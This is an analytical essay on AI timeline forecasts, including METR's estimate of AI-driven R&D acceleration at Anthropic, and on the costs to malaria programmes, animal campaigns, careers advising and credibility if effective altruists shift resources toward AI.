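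Anthropic's own capability index also jumped when Mythos appeared, rising by about six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin took this as a sign that the jump came from the model's unusual size. He added that it would be a big deal if progress sped up again with Anthropic's next models.

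METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

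Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

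The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. One of METR's explanations was that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real.

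Whether forecasts need to change depends largely on whether progress is 1.9 or 1.4 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. At 1.9, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues took from the report. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. At 1.4, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.3. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. If the lower figure is right, hardly anyone needs to change their forecast.

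Even the larger figure doesn't show that AI research now sustains itself. Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic. In informal polls, staff using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress only doubled. Either they overestimated the help, as people tend to, or something else, most likely limited computing power, is holding the research back. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would still need chips to run experiments, and Wiblin thought its rate of progress might only double or might rise tenfold or twentyfold. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck, but the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks.

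The AI Futures Project projected the trend forward in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028 for its superhuman researcher. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods draw on the same few months at the same company. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though it doubted that they would change the main conclusion.

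Suppose that evidence like METR's is twice as likely to appear in a world where transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 as in one where it doesn't. The odds then double, and the probability rises from 27.5 to 43 percent. A reader who puts more weight on the redactions might use a factor of 1.5 and get 36 percent, and one who trusts METR's main estimate might use 3 and get 53 percent. About 40 percent seems a reasonable middle estimate.

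One can get the low figure by averaging Ord's 20 percent and Erdil's 10 and treating the November evidence as noise. One can get the high figure by starting from 50 percent, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range for the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. If half of the remaining probability falls in 2028 through 2030, the total is 75 percent, or about 70 after allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

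| Estimate | By end of 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The last two columns are rougher than the first because they come from stretching Ord's and Kokotajlo's distributions in the same way, and a difference of five points is too small to be reliable. But in two of the three rows, timelines are more likely than not to run long.

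### How past forecasts turned out

If people who forecast AI have always been too early, all three rows should move later. The record is more mixed than that.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | They couldn't by 1985 | Too early |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: researchers will largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation | They didn't | Too early |
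| Eliezer Yudkowsky, around 2000: AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't | Too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists, because AI will outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still employ and train them | Too early |
| Metaculus users, around 2020: AGI is about 50 years away | Their estimate fell to about 5 years by 2025 | Probably too late |
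| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 | Too late |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within six months | True of many teams at Anthropic, but not generally | Too early |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November | METR's main estimate implies about 1.7 | Probably too late |

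Simon and Minsky helped to found the field of AI, and both predicted human-level AI decades too early. Their mistakes are a good reason to keep some probability on late dates, however exciting the current systems are. They are weaker evidence about effective altruism, which didn't exist until the 2000s, and neither man had anything like today's measurements to extrapolate from.

Yudkowsky's example is harder to dismiss, because he did a great deal to persuade people that advanced AI could be dangerous, and some of them became effective altruists. In his early twenties he expected AI to overtake humanity within about a decade. A charity that reorganised around that forecast in 2001 would have been preparing for something that didn't happen in that decade or the next.

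Hinton made a different mistake. AI did become good at reading many medical images, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans to order. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Amodei's forecast went wrong in a similar way, because he was describing the fastest teams and the rest of the industry lagged behind. Both men predicted what AI could do more accurately than how soon people would let it do the job.

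Forecasters who made the opposite mistake were mostly predicting how AI would do on tests. The Olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) to estimate various risks and argue about them. The AI experts put the chance of a gold medal at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 percent, but it happened five months before the deadline.

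Surveys of AI researchers also lagged behind events. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2061, and in 2022 by 2059. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the expected wait was about 30 percent shorter, as Ord notes in the Forethought essay. The researchers must have known before 2023 that AI was improving. Paul Christiano said in March 2026 that events were at about the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. In the context of his warning, he seems to have meant that AI was moving faster than in 90 percent of the futures he had considered.

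Effective altruism's best-known figures haven't usually forecast very early dates. In 2021 Karnofsky put transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and roughly two thirds by 2100. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* cited an estimate of 8 percent by 2036. If anything, both sets of estimates now look too slow, though nobody can score them definitively until transformative AI arrives.

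In April 2022, a week after Google announced a powerful language model, an anonymous forum user urged the movement's leaders to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The user thought dangerous AI might be only three to seven years away, but then retracted the post. A critic replied that he strongly disagreed with giving AGI even a 10 percent chance within ten years. The alarm looks less foolish now than when the user retracted it, since the seven years don't end until 2029.

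### Bouchard's warning and the comparison with FTX

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (Bouchard, 2025) gives the fullest version of the overconfidence charge. Yarrow Bouchard, who criticised "fake graphs" on the forum, thinks AGI will probably come one day but that "it's not even close to the moment". Bouchard argues that investors have created a financial bubble, that AI isn't making a profit, and that it can't do much that businesses will pay for. Bouchard fears that when the bubble bursts, believers in short timelines will either reinterpret their forecasts until they seem correct or push the date back and carry on as before.

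Bouchard had real examples of the second habit. Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median was close to the dates in *AI 2027* when the authors began writing it. By the end of 2025, people were joking that it should be called *AI 2029*. Bouchard also noted that the Metaculus date had slipped by three years in one year and calculated that at that rate it would reach 2057 by 2033, while acknowledging in a footnote that this calculation is ridiculous.

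Much of the evidence in the post is now out of date. Within months, businesses were spending enormous sums on AI. Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year by May 2026, and its gross margin on serving its models had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent in a year, according to Wiblin. That margin excludes research and training, so it doesn't show that the company as a whole was profitable, but customers must have found the models useful to spend that much. The post's joke about *AI 2027* is out of date too. The AI Futures Project estimates from METR's figures that the real speed-up is five months ahead of the one in the scenario.

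The bubble could still burst, but that would be strong evidence against short timelines only if it happened because AI turned out to be bad at ordinary work, since AI that can't handle customer service isn't about to automate science. Bouchard argued that a crash would be a strong sign that optimism about AI was misplaced, but also said in the comments that investors were pricing in only better office software and customer service, not AGI. If so, they could lose a lot of money just by building too many data centres, and we would learn little about AGI from that.

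In the replies, a user called Mjreard agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how close AGI was and would lose some credibility, but thought that even a 10 percent chance of transformative AI this decade justified what they were doing about it. Another user, Arepo, said this didn't follow, because most of the probability might still lie in later decades, and money spent on AI might otherwise have prevented a nuclear war in the meantime. Arepo's argument is stronger, because a 10 percent chance can justify some work on AI but doesn't determine how much of the movement should do it.

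David Mathers, who knew people in the movement's early days in Oxford, distinguished effective altruists who are confident that AGI is close from those who think it might be and are willing to take a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. A missed date would embarrass the first group much more than the second, because the second never relied on it. Another commenter, Jason, thought Bouchard was complaining both that effective altruists put too many resources into AI and that they had become careless about evidence since ChatGPT. The second complaint could be true even if the resources were in the right place.

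Bouchard hoped that the end of the AI bubble would be "the FTX collapse 2.0" for effective altruism. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the movement's largest donors. The exchange's failure in November 2022 revealed that he had been misusing customers' money, and the grants he had promised disappeared. Bouchard did not expect a moral scandal or a funding drought this time, but hoped that effective altruists would examine their beliefs at least as eagerly as they did then, since over 99 percent of them had no direct link to FTX, while most had helped to shape the movement's views on AI.

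FTX is a poor precedent for judging AI timelines. Bankman-Fried hid what he was doing, and ordinary effective altruists could not inspect his accounts, whereas forecasts about AI are public and anyone can criticise the graphs, as Bouchard did. The cryptocurrency fraud also does not change how likely transformative AI is to arrive by 2030.

The Bankman-Fried case is a better precedent for how a whole movement can make the same mistake. Many people trusted him partly because others they respected did. If effective altruists take their timelines from one another in the same way, a hundred people who agree on 2027 may hold only a few independent opinions between them. METR's redactions make this worse, because nearly everyone now has to rely on the judgement of the few people who saw the evidence. Zvi asked forecasters why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying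 for months. It was a fair question, and people who changed their minds so much because of one report could also change them back because of another.

### How far the record should move a forecast

Past forecasts have been too early about when AI would take over whole jobs and too late about when it would gain new abilities. Transformative AI depends on both, so this record is not a good reason to shift every forecast later. If anything, someone who expects AI to change the world only once it can run companies and hospitals should forecast a slightly later date than someone who thinks automated AI research will be enough.

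Forecasts have moved by years in both directions, which is a good reason to spread them over a wider range of dates. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after one report. The Metaculus median moved later by more than two years during 2025. Anyone whose plan would fail if her forecast moved by three years should assume that the forecast will move that much.

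Forecasters can allow for this by giving some weight to estimates they disagree with. Suppose a believer in short timelines, who puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at 70 percent, accepts a one-in-four chance that her whole approach is wrong and the low estimate of 15 percent is right. Her forecast falls to 56 percent. A sceptic at 15 percent who gives the same weight to the high estimate should rise to 29 percent. They still disagree, but the believer now sees a 44 percent chance that timelines run long, and the sceptic can no longer treat early arrival as a remote possibility.

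## Estimating the loss to people and animals who would have been helped

If effective altruists move money from malaria prevention to AI, some children will die whom that money would have saved. The number of deaths depends on three quantities:

deaths = D × (1 − r) / c

D is the money that would otherwise have gone to malaria prevention, r is the share of it that other donors replace, and c is the cost of averting one death. The same formula works for other causes if c is the cost of another unit of benefit, such as one hen spending a year outside a cage.

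Suppose a donor moves $40 million a year for five years from malaria and similar programmes to AI work, so that D is $200 million. If nobody replaces the money and it costs $5,000 to avert a death, 40,000 more people die, most of them young children. The $5,000 is a round figure, though Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* uses the same figure for a gift split between bednets and malaria medicine. If the donor moved the money in 2026 and never moved it back, the additional deaths, at 8,000 a year, would reach 56,000 by 2033 and 272,000 by 2060.

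D can be much smaller than the sum that goes to AI. If an early employee of an AI company gives $200 million to AI safety, but would otherwise have given a quarter of it to malaria charities and left the rest in the bank, D is $50 million and the loss is 10,000 lives.

### How GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life

The cost of a death averted varies by programme. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, which it last updated in September 2025, its grants from 2022 to 2024 saved lives at these average costs:

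| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
| Bednets | $5,500 |

Yet it costs only about $7 to protect a child with the medicine, and about $6 to provide a net. Saving a life costs so much more because most of the children would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2024) showed the steps for a typical grant, using $3,000 of malaria medicine in Nigeria:

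1. A monthly course costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. Each child needs 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season, so 498 children get full protection.
3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill 4.1 children a year in this group. (GiveWell includes some older children who don't take the medicine but catch less malaria because the younger ones do.)
4. About 70 percent of those deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season.
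5. The medicine prevents 46 percent of them, or 1.3.
6. Because of the donation, other funders move some of their own money from malaria medicine to other programmes. Allowing for this leaves 1.0 life saved.

GiveWell's costs already allow for governments and large aid funds that would have paid for the same programme. To avoid double counting when the formula uses these costs, r should cover only donors who give more because this donor left.

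The allowance is larger for bednets. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) puts the chance that other funders would have paid for the nets at 20 to 60 percent, depending on the country. For Uganda, GiveWell's estimate rises from about $3,400 to about $5,000 per death averted, mostly because of this adjustment. GiveWell admits it hasn't systematically checked whether other funders covered the gaps it left.

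All these numbers are uncertain, partly because records of why people die are poor in the places where malaria is worst. GiveWell's best guess is that, without nets, malaria and its indirect effects would kill 0.64 percent of young Ugandan children each year. Its staff think there is only an even chance that the true rate lies between 0.3 and 0.9 percent. With everything else held fixed, that range implies a cost per death prevented of about $3,600 to $10,700. GiveWell also assumes that for every death attributed to malaria in official estimates, the disease contributes to another 0.75 deaths from other causes, and calls this a highly uncertain guess.

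GiveWell's totals imply similar costs per life saved. Its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) records $427 million directed to programmes that GiveWell expects to save about 86,000 lives, or roughly $5,000 per life. The life-saving grants must have cost somewhat less per life, because some of the money went to programmes with other aims, such as treating anaemia. Since it was founded, GiveWell has sent more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, which it expects to save more than 235,000 lives, at around $4,300 each. But these figures all come from GiveWell's own models, so they would agree even if the models shared a mistake. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and, in guidance updated in September 2026, tells readers not to take them literally.

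Outside critics think GiveWell is too optimistic about nets. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* argues, for example, that GiveWell missed some evidence on whether children who avoid malaria earn more as adults. The institute expects this evidence to lower the total value of the Against Malaria Foundation's nets by 14 percent. That correction wouldn't change the number of deaths the nets avert. Higher earnings make up about a third of the benefits in GiveWell's Uganda model, and a formula that counts only deaths leaves them out. So the loss includes more than the 40,000 deaths, even if GiveWell overestimates the gain in earnings.

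### Diminishing returns

Average costs overstate the loss when a single donor leaves, because charities can cut their least effective work first. GiveWell (2021) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity can spend $1 million to save 200 lives at $5,000 each in the places with the most malaria, then another $2 million to save 250 lives at $8,000 each in places with less. If the charity has raised $3 million and a donor withdraws $2 million, it can no longer save the 250 lives that would have cost $8,000 each.

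This holds even for a donor who gave only to the best programme on GiveWell's list. If she stops giving, GiveWell can fill the gap from its general funds and drop the weakest grant it would otherwise have made. The people who lose out may live in another country and need a different medicine, so she can't identify them by looking at the charity she left.

A proper estimate of the loss therefore requires the cost of saving a life in the weakest programmes that GiveWell still funds. Since the spring of 2026, its threshold has been 6 times its benchmark, which is the good that the same money would do as cash for people living on about $2.15 a day. In footnotes to its 2023 recommendations, GiveWell estimated that vaccination incentives in Yobe State, Nigeria, were 6 times as good as cash and cost $9,000 per life saved, and that nets in Chad were 5.5 times as good and cost $14,000. These estimates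 are three years old, but GiveWell says that its old and new multiples are comparable.

| Cost per death averted | Deaths if nobody replaces the $200 million | Deaths if others replace half |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 (vitamin A, average) | 57,000 | 29,000 |
| $5,000 (round figure) | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| $5,500 (bednets, average) | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| $9,000 (vaccination incentives, near the threshold) | 22,000 | 11,000 |
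| $14,000 (bednets, near the threshold) | 14,000 | 7,000 |

For one donor, the last two rows are the best guide. Her $40 million a year is about 4 percent of what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026, so GiveWell could absorb the loss by dropping programmes near its threshold. If many donors left at once, it would have to cancel increasingly cost-effective programmes, and the lost funding per life lost would fall towards $5,000. The same would happen if Coefficient Giving's billion-dollar surge ended and nobody replaced the money. With a threshold of 10 times the benchmark, bednet programmes that barely qualified would save a life for about $7,700, so the donor's $200 million would save about 26,000 lives.

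How much of the money others would replace is much harder to estimate. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 year, 49 percent more than the year before, and returning donors gave 77 percent more. But other donors would presumably have given most of that whether or not one donor had left for AI, so it doesn't count as replacement. The growth reduces the loss in a different way. It lets GiveWell fund weaker programmes, so the last dollar it receives does less good.

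Coefficient Giving is the most likely source of real replacement. It said in its July 2026 announcement that it tries to keep its threshold for health grants about level with GiveWell's. If GiveWell lost a large donor and had to raise its threshold, Coefficient would have a reason to send it more. But some of that money would come out of Coefficient's other health work, such as scientific research and advocacy. The malaria programmes would survive, and people who would have benefited from the research would bear part of the loss. I think half is a generous guess for r, excluding money that only moves within global health.

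### What the American aid cuts changed

In 2025 the United States froze or cancelled much of its foreign aid. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (2025), a *Lancet* study by Cavalcanti and colleagues, forecast that the cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty interval 8.5 to 19.7 million), including about 4.5 million among children under five. According to CIDRAP's *USAID defunding could lead to 14 million deaths worldwide*, the researchers used data from 133 countries and territories, some of which had received a great deal of American aid and some none. They estimated how the aid had affected death rates from 2001 to 2021, then simulated the years to 2030.

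This is weaker evidence than a trial of bednets, because countries that receive a lot of aid differ from others in many ways, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. The forecast also depends on the cuts staying in place. ISGlobal, an institute that publicised the research, noted that the outcome could change with how governments and institutions respond. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* describes a broader analysis of cuts to aid from all countries. That analysis's total presumably includes many of the same deaths, so adding the two totals would double-count them.

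Effective altruists could not have filled a gap of this size. At $5,000 each, averting 14 million deaths would cost $70 billion, about seventy times what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. But the cuts could raise or lower the good done by each dollar they give.

The main reason to think a dollar does more good is that other funders are less likely to pay for the same work. GiveWell's adjustment for Ugandan nets reflects the chance that someone else, such as the American malaria programme, would have paid for them. If nobody else would pay, the cost per death averted falls from about $5,000 back to $3,400, and $200 million saves 59,000 lives instead of 40,000.

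A little money can also keep a much larger system working. In July 2025, American shipments of malaria tests to Nigeria were running late, and GiveWell expected several states to run out for two to four months. GiveWell's *CHAI — Malaria RDT Emergency Procurement in Nigeria (July 2025)* recommended $842,400 for about 3 million tests, or 28 cents each. Without tests, clinics can't easily tell which feverish children have malaria, even if they still have the staff and medicine to treat them.

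In April 2025 GiveWell recommended about $3.2 million so that six African countries could prepare their malaria medicine campaigns during the freeze on American funding. That funding did resume in time for the campaigns everywhere except Cameroon, according to GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps*. GiveWell had made much of its support recoverable, which was sensible when nobody knew whether the gap would last.

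By 2026, new donations seem to have affected GiveWell's funding threshold more than the cuts did, since GiveWell lowered it. GiveWell reported that only around $50 million of the $400 million it had granted by the middle of the year directly addressed the cuts. So moving donations to AI in the first months of the freeze may have led to more deaths per dollar than moving them now.

### Farmed animals

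The best-known estimate for farmed animals, made in 2019 by Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities, is that corporate campaigns affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. In these campaigns, animal groups press food companies to promise welfare improvements, such as buying only cage-free eggs.

With these figures, moving $200 million out of corporate campaigns would affect between 1.8 billion and 24 billion years of chicken life, or half that if other donors replaced half the money. A year of chicken life can mean about eight meat chickens, because farmers slaughter most of them at six or seven weeks, but it is less than the usual lifetime of one laying hen.

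The top of this range is 13 times the bottom. For bednets, even GiveWell's range for Uganda's malaria death rate, one of the most uncertain numbers in its model, spans only a factor of three. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that the campaign estimate is less certain, because researchers have run randomised trials of bednets and can't randomly assign supermarket chains to face a campaign. An estimate for a campaign has to include guesses about how many companies will keep their promises, and how much later they would have changed without the campaign. A campaign gets ten times as much credit if the company would otherwise have given up cages twenty years later rather than two.

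The range also leaves out how much better the chickens' lives become. Someone who thinks leaving a cage makes a hen's life 50 percent better will estimate a loss five times as large as someone who thinks it makes her life 10 percent better. Comparing that loss with a child's death also requires deciding how much a hen's suffering matters, and reasonable people disagree about this by far more than a factor of 13.

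The $200 million figure is probably too high for another reason. Šimčikas studied past campaigns, which had much smaller budgets, and campaigners had good reason to start with the companies most likely to give in. An extra $40 million a year would have to go to harder targets, or to countries with few experienced groups. His estimate is more reliable for a small shift in funding. If campaigns today are as effective as the ones he studied, a donor who moved $1 million would affect between 9 million and 120 million years of chicken life.

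Other donors would probably replace less of the lost funding for animals than for malaria. GiveWell had more than 35,000 donors in 2025, whereas farmed animal groups rely on a much smaller number of large funders. If one of those funders moved to AI, an animal group would have fewer other donors to ask than a malaria charity would.

### Why later giving does not undo the loss

A donor who decides in 2032 that short AI timelines were wrong can go back to funding global health, but she can't save anyone who died while her money went elsewhere. Another $200 million would save other children, but it would make up for the earlier deaths only if it were more than she would otherwise have given. Even if AI one day eliminates malaria, that will be too late for a child who died in 2029.

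Her money may also buy less when she returns. GiveWell generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time, partly because donors fund the best opportunities first. If malaria vaccines reduce deaths, each net will save fewer lives. Fewer deaths would be very good news, but she would have fewer chances to make up for what she missed.

Programmes take time to restart. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* describes a $10.4 million grant to extend malaria medicine to 31 more health districts in 2026 and 2027. The programme aims to reach about a million children a year, aged three months to five years. If the money had gone elsewhere and returned in 2028, many of those children would have been too old for the programme, and Malaria Consortium would also have had to find and train people to run it. Coefficient Giving likewise says that growing charities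 need time to hire staff, expand into new regions and make more ambitious plans.

A bednet gives about two years of effective protection in most countries, and the World Health Organization usually recommends a new mass distribution every three years. A donor who withdraws just before a distribution can leave a whole region with worn-out nets for years.

If donors leave, animal campaigns could also lose some of the gains those donors have already paid for. A company that has promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens may quietly drop the promise if the group that won it no longer has staff to check. Campaigners who come back five years later might have to win the same promise again from a company that has learned it can wait them out.

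### Giving to global health sooner

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from short timelines and give more to global health now. ScienceMon, a biologist who works on lung disease and doesn't feel able to do anything useful about AI safety, took this view in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), on the Effective Altruism Forum. ScienceMon argues that money does more good now if superintelligence will arrive soon. If it goes horribly, ScienceMon won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help much.

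Other forum users weren't sure the possibilities were so simple. CalebMaresca worried that AI could take almost everyone's job without making them rich, leaving billions of people in need and making savings much more valuable. Farmed animals might also still need help after AI had gone well for humans. Tristan Cook thought it more likely that money would stop being useful, and favoured giving faster. Jackson Wagner had earlier written that a funder who expected AI to transform the world and responded by spending everything on quick welfare gains "almost seems like parody". He told ScienceMon that he was referring to the largest funders, and that individuals who gave to effective health charities were doing something very admirable.

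CalebMaresca's scenario is a good reason to keep some savings, but ScienceMon's plan is much easier to defend if AI comes late. Suppose a donor planned to give $200 million to malaria programmes over twenty years but gives it all in the first five. If the rush raises her average cost per life saved from $5,000 to $6,000, she saves about 33,000 people instead of 40,000. Her mistaken forecast means that about 7,000 fewer people are saved, whereas she would have saved none of the 40,000 if she had moved the money to AI. She might even save more people than she would have over twenty years, since Coefficient Giving expects saving a life to cost less now than it will when more donors arrive.

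If the new donors Coefficient Giving expects don't appear, charities will have hired staff and expanded into new districts but will have no funding for the next malaria season.

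## Estimating the loss to organisations, careers and credibility

A donor who decides that AI isn't coming soon can send her next donation to a malaria charity. An organisation that has rebuilt itself around AI needs longer to change direction, as does someone who gave up a doctorate. People who warned the public that AI would arrive by a certain date have the least control over their recovery, because others decide whether to listen to them again.

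### A careers service for all causes

When 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI, a forum user called Rocky found the new direction valuable and even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Rocky argued that nobody could easily replicate a careers service for all causes that had been refined over thirteen years, ranked high in search results, and had the community's trust and a well-known name. Rocky wanted the AI work to have a separate organisation and name because newer and smaller projects couldn't fill the gap in the short term. Rocky also argued that the shift might even be bad for AI safety, because if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics doing their best work immediately, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

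In reply, an 80,000 Hours staff member accepted that the risks to the wider movement were real and said a separate AI website was still possible. But they thought the loss was smaller than Rocky feared, because the career guide would stay up and taught people to compare causes for themselves, and because 80,000 Hours had told readers for years that AI was the top problem. Leaving the website alone also had a drawback, since the site no longer conveyed how urgent the staff thought AI was.

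That is a good argument for being candid, but a new AI website could have been just as candid. It would have lacked the old website's audience and name, but Rocky wanted to keep those for other causes, and the two sides could not both have full use of them.

Probably Good, a careers adviser that covers many causes, is the most obvious replacement. Its own figures come from Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), and those for the older organisation come from a review by 80,000 Hours:

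| | 80,000 Hours in 2024 | Probably Good by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advising calls | 1,317 | over 500 in about 18 months |
| Clicks on job listings | 961,519 | over 150,000 a year |
| Newsletter subscribers | 562,535 | over 13,000 |

Probably Good had reached roughly a quarter of 80,000 Hours' yearly calls, a sixth of its clicks and a fortieth of its subscribers. It doesn't need to match those totals to make up for the shift, since 80,000 Hours still exists and many of its 2024 calls were already about AI. Probably Good has also grown fast, with 38 times as many job clicks as in its previous evaluation period. But it isn't clear that the shift caused this growth, because the Coefficient Giving grant that paid for it came in late 2024, months before 80,000 Hours announced the shift.

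Probably Good says it has helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers. A reader asked how many of them would have moved anyway. The staff replied that they ask people how likely the change would have been without help, and called their method very much a work in progress.

Many other organisations give career advice. The Career Advising Meta Forum, a working group of such organisations, listed them in 2025 with rough numbers of people advised each year. Excluding 80,000 Hours and one AI specialist, they advise about 2,500 people a year in total, compared with 1,400 to 1,600 for 80,000 Hours. Most of these services existed before the shift, so they can't be counted as replacements, and some people will have used more than one. But a doctor, a management consultant or a Norwegian student can still get advice on causes other than AI.

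In autumn 2026, Animal Advocacy Careers, which serves people who want to help farmed animals, was hiring a chief operating officer and described itself as entering a period of significant growth. It said it had helped more than 400 people into roles they probably wouldn't otherwise have got. Its five-year review, written in 2024, reported 105 roles filled, so either the work has sped up greatly or the staff now count differently.

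Rocky's argument is stronger about how people first discover these services. In the movement's 2024 survey, 59 percent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, more than named anything else. BiologyTranslated, a young forum user, recalled in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* finding the website's long list of world problems and, with help from its advisers, turning from clinical medicine towards preventing pandemics. BiologyTranslated thought there was a more than even chance they would never have joined the movement without the material on causes other than AI. They also wished that 80,000 Hours had given notice, so that groups like Probably Good had time to prepare. Another user preferred the "blatant honesty" of the announcement, since the movement's institutions had been steering people towards AI for years without saying so plainly.

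80,000 Hours still does some work on causes other than AI. According to its *Half-year update* (2026), the new edition of its career guide, due from Penguin Random House in May 2026, would keep its focus on fulfilling, high-impact careers and add two chapters on AI. The head of its advising team wrote in the thread *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that the team would still speak to people interested in animal welfare but would set a higher bar for them. Another commenter advised organisers to refer only students who were leaning towards AI or might suit it. Job board staff now spend less time on global health and animal welfare, and acknowledge that they might miss less established organisations. So the loss is mostly missed opportunities, such as a student group not referring someone for advising or the job board not listing a small charity's vacancy.

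Such losses take years to show. In 2019 Animal Advocacy Careers ran a randomised trial of its online course and its one-to-one advice. After six months the two looked equally effective and the course looked cheaper, so the staff paused the advice for a year. They later found that they had favoured the wrong programme. The staff judged that the course had a major influence on fewer than five of 30 people who changed careers after taking it, while advice more often changed someone's direction and led to more important jobs. Similarly, a check on global health charities six months after the 80,000 Hours announcement would have shown very little, because the students those charities might have lost hadn't graduated yet.

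80,000 Hours could start updating its old articles again, since they are still online, but its growth around AI may make it harder to change back. By early 2026 it had grown to 50 staff, hired podcast staff to produce more about AI, and tried to attract "AI-first" audiences, who may not want advice about other problems such as malaria. Another forum user, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to promise in advance to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it planned to identify warning signs. Without a public promise, the decision to go back would fall to people who had mostly joined, or stayed, to work on AI.

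### Leaving a career and coming back

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who left doctorates or professions because they expected AI within a few years. The best evidence comes from a few people's accounts of their own choices and from the job markets they would have to re-enter.

Toby Ord gives the clearest account of putting off a long project. Before he wrote *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, he worried that AGI might be too close for a book to matter. He wrote it anyway and considers it one of the best things he has done. He recalls in the Forethought essay that he then thought there wasn't enough time for another, an argument he now believes he gave too much weight. If he was mistaken, the loss is a book that doesn't exist, and nobody can say how good it would have been. A doctorate someone never finishes is a similar loss, small in the first year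 and larger in the years when she would have been leading her own research.

Trying to change career can also go badly even if one's timelines are right. The head of advising at 80,000 Hours struggled with rejection when looking for impactful work, and suspected that this had substantially slowed their progress. Many others will have the same experience. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. Its survey of 91 organisations about its job board found that the number of weaker candidates applying through the board had risen. Resigning before applying is much riskier than waiting for an offer.

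How hard it is to return depends on the field. Devex's *3 ways to get your 2026 job hunt started strong*, a newsletter for aid workers, described the most competitive job market in recent memory after the closure of USAID, America's aid agency. Idealist (2026), a job site for non-profits, surveyed more than 5,800 employers and job seekers in the United States and also found unstable hiring. Neither problem came from the shift to AI, but a health programme manager who left in 2025 would face both if she wanted her old job back in 2027. Her former employer could probably choose from many good applicants, so the cause would lose less than she would.

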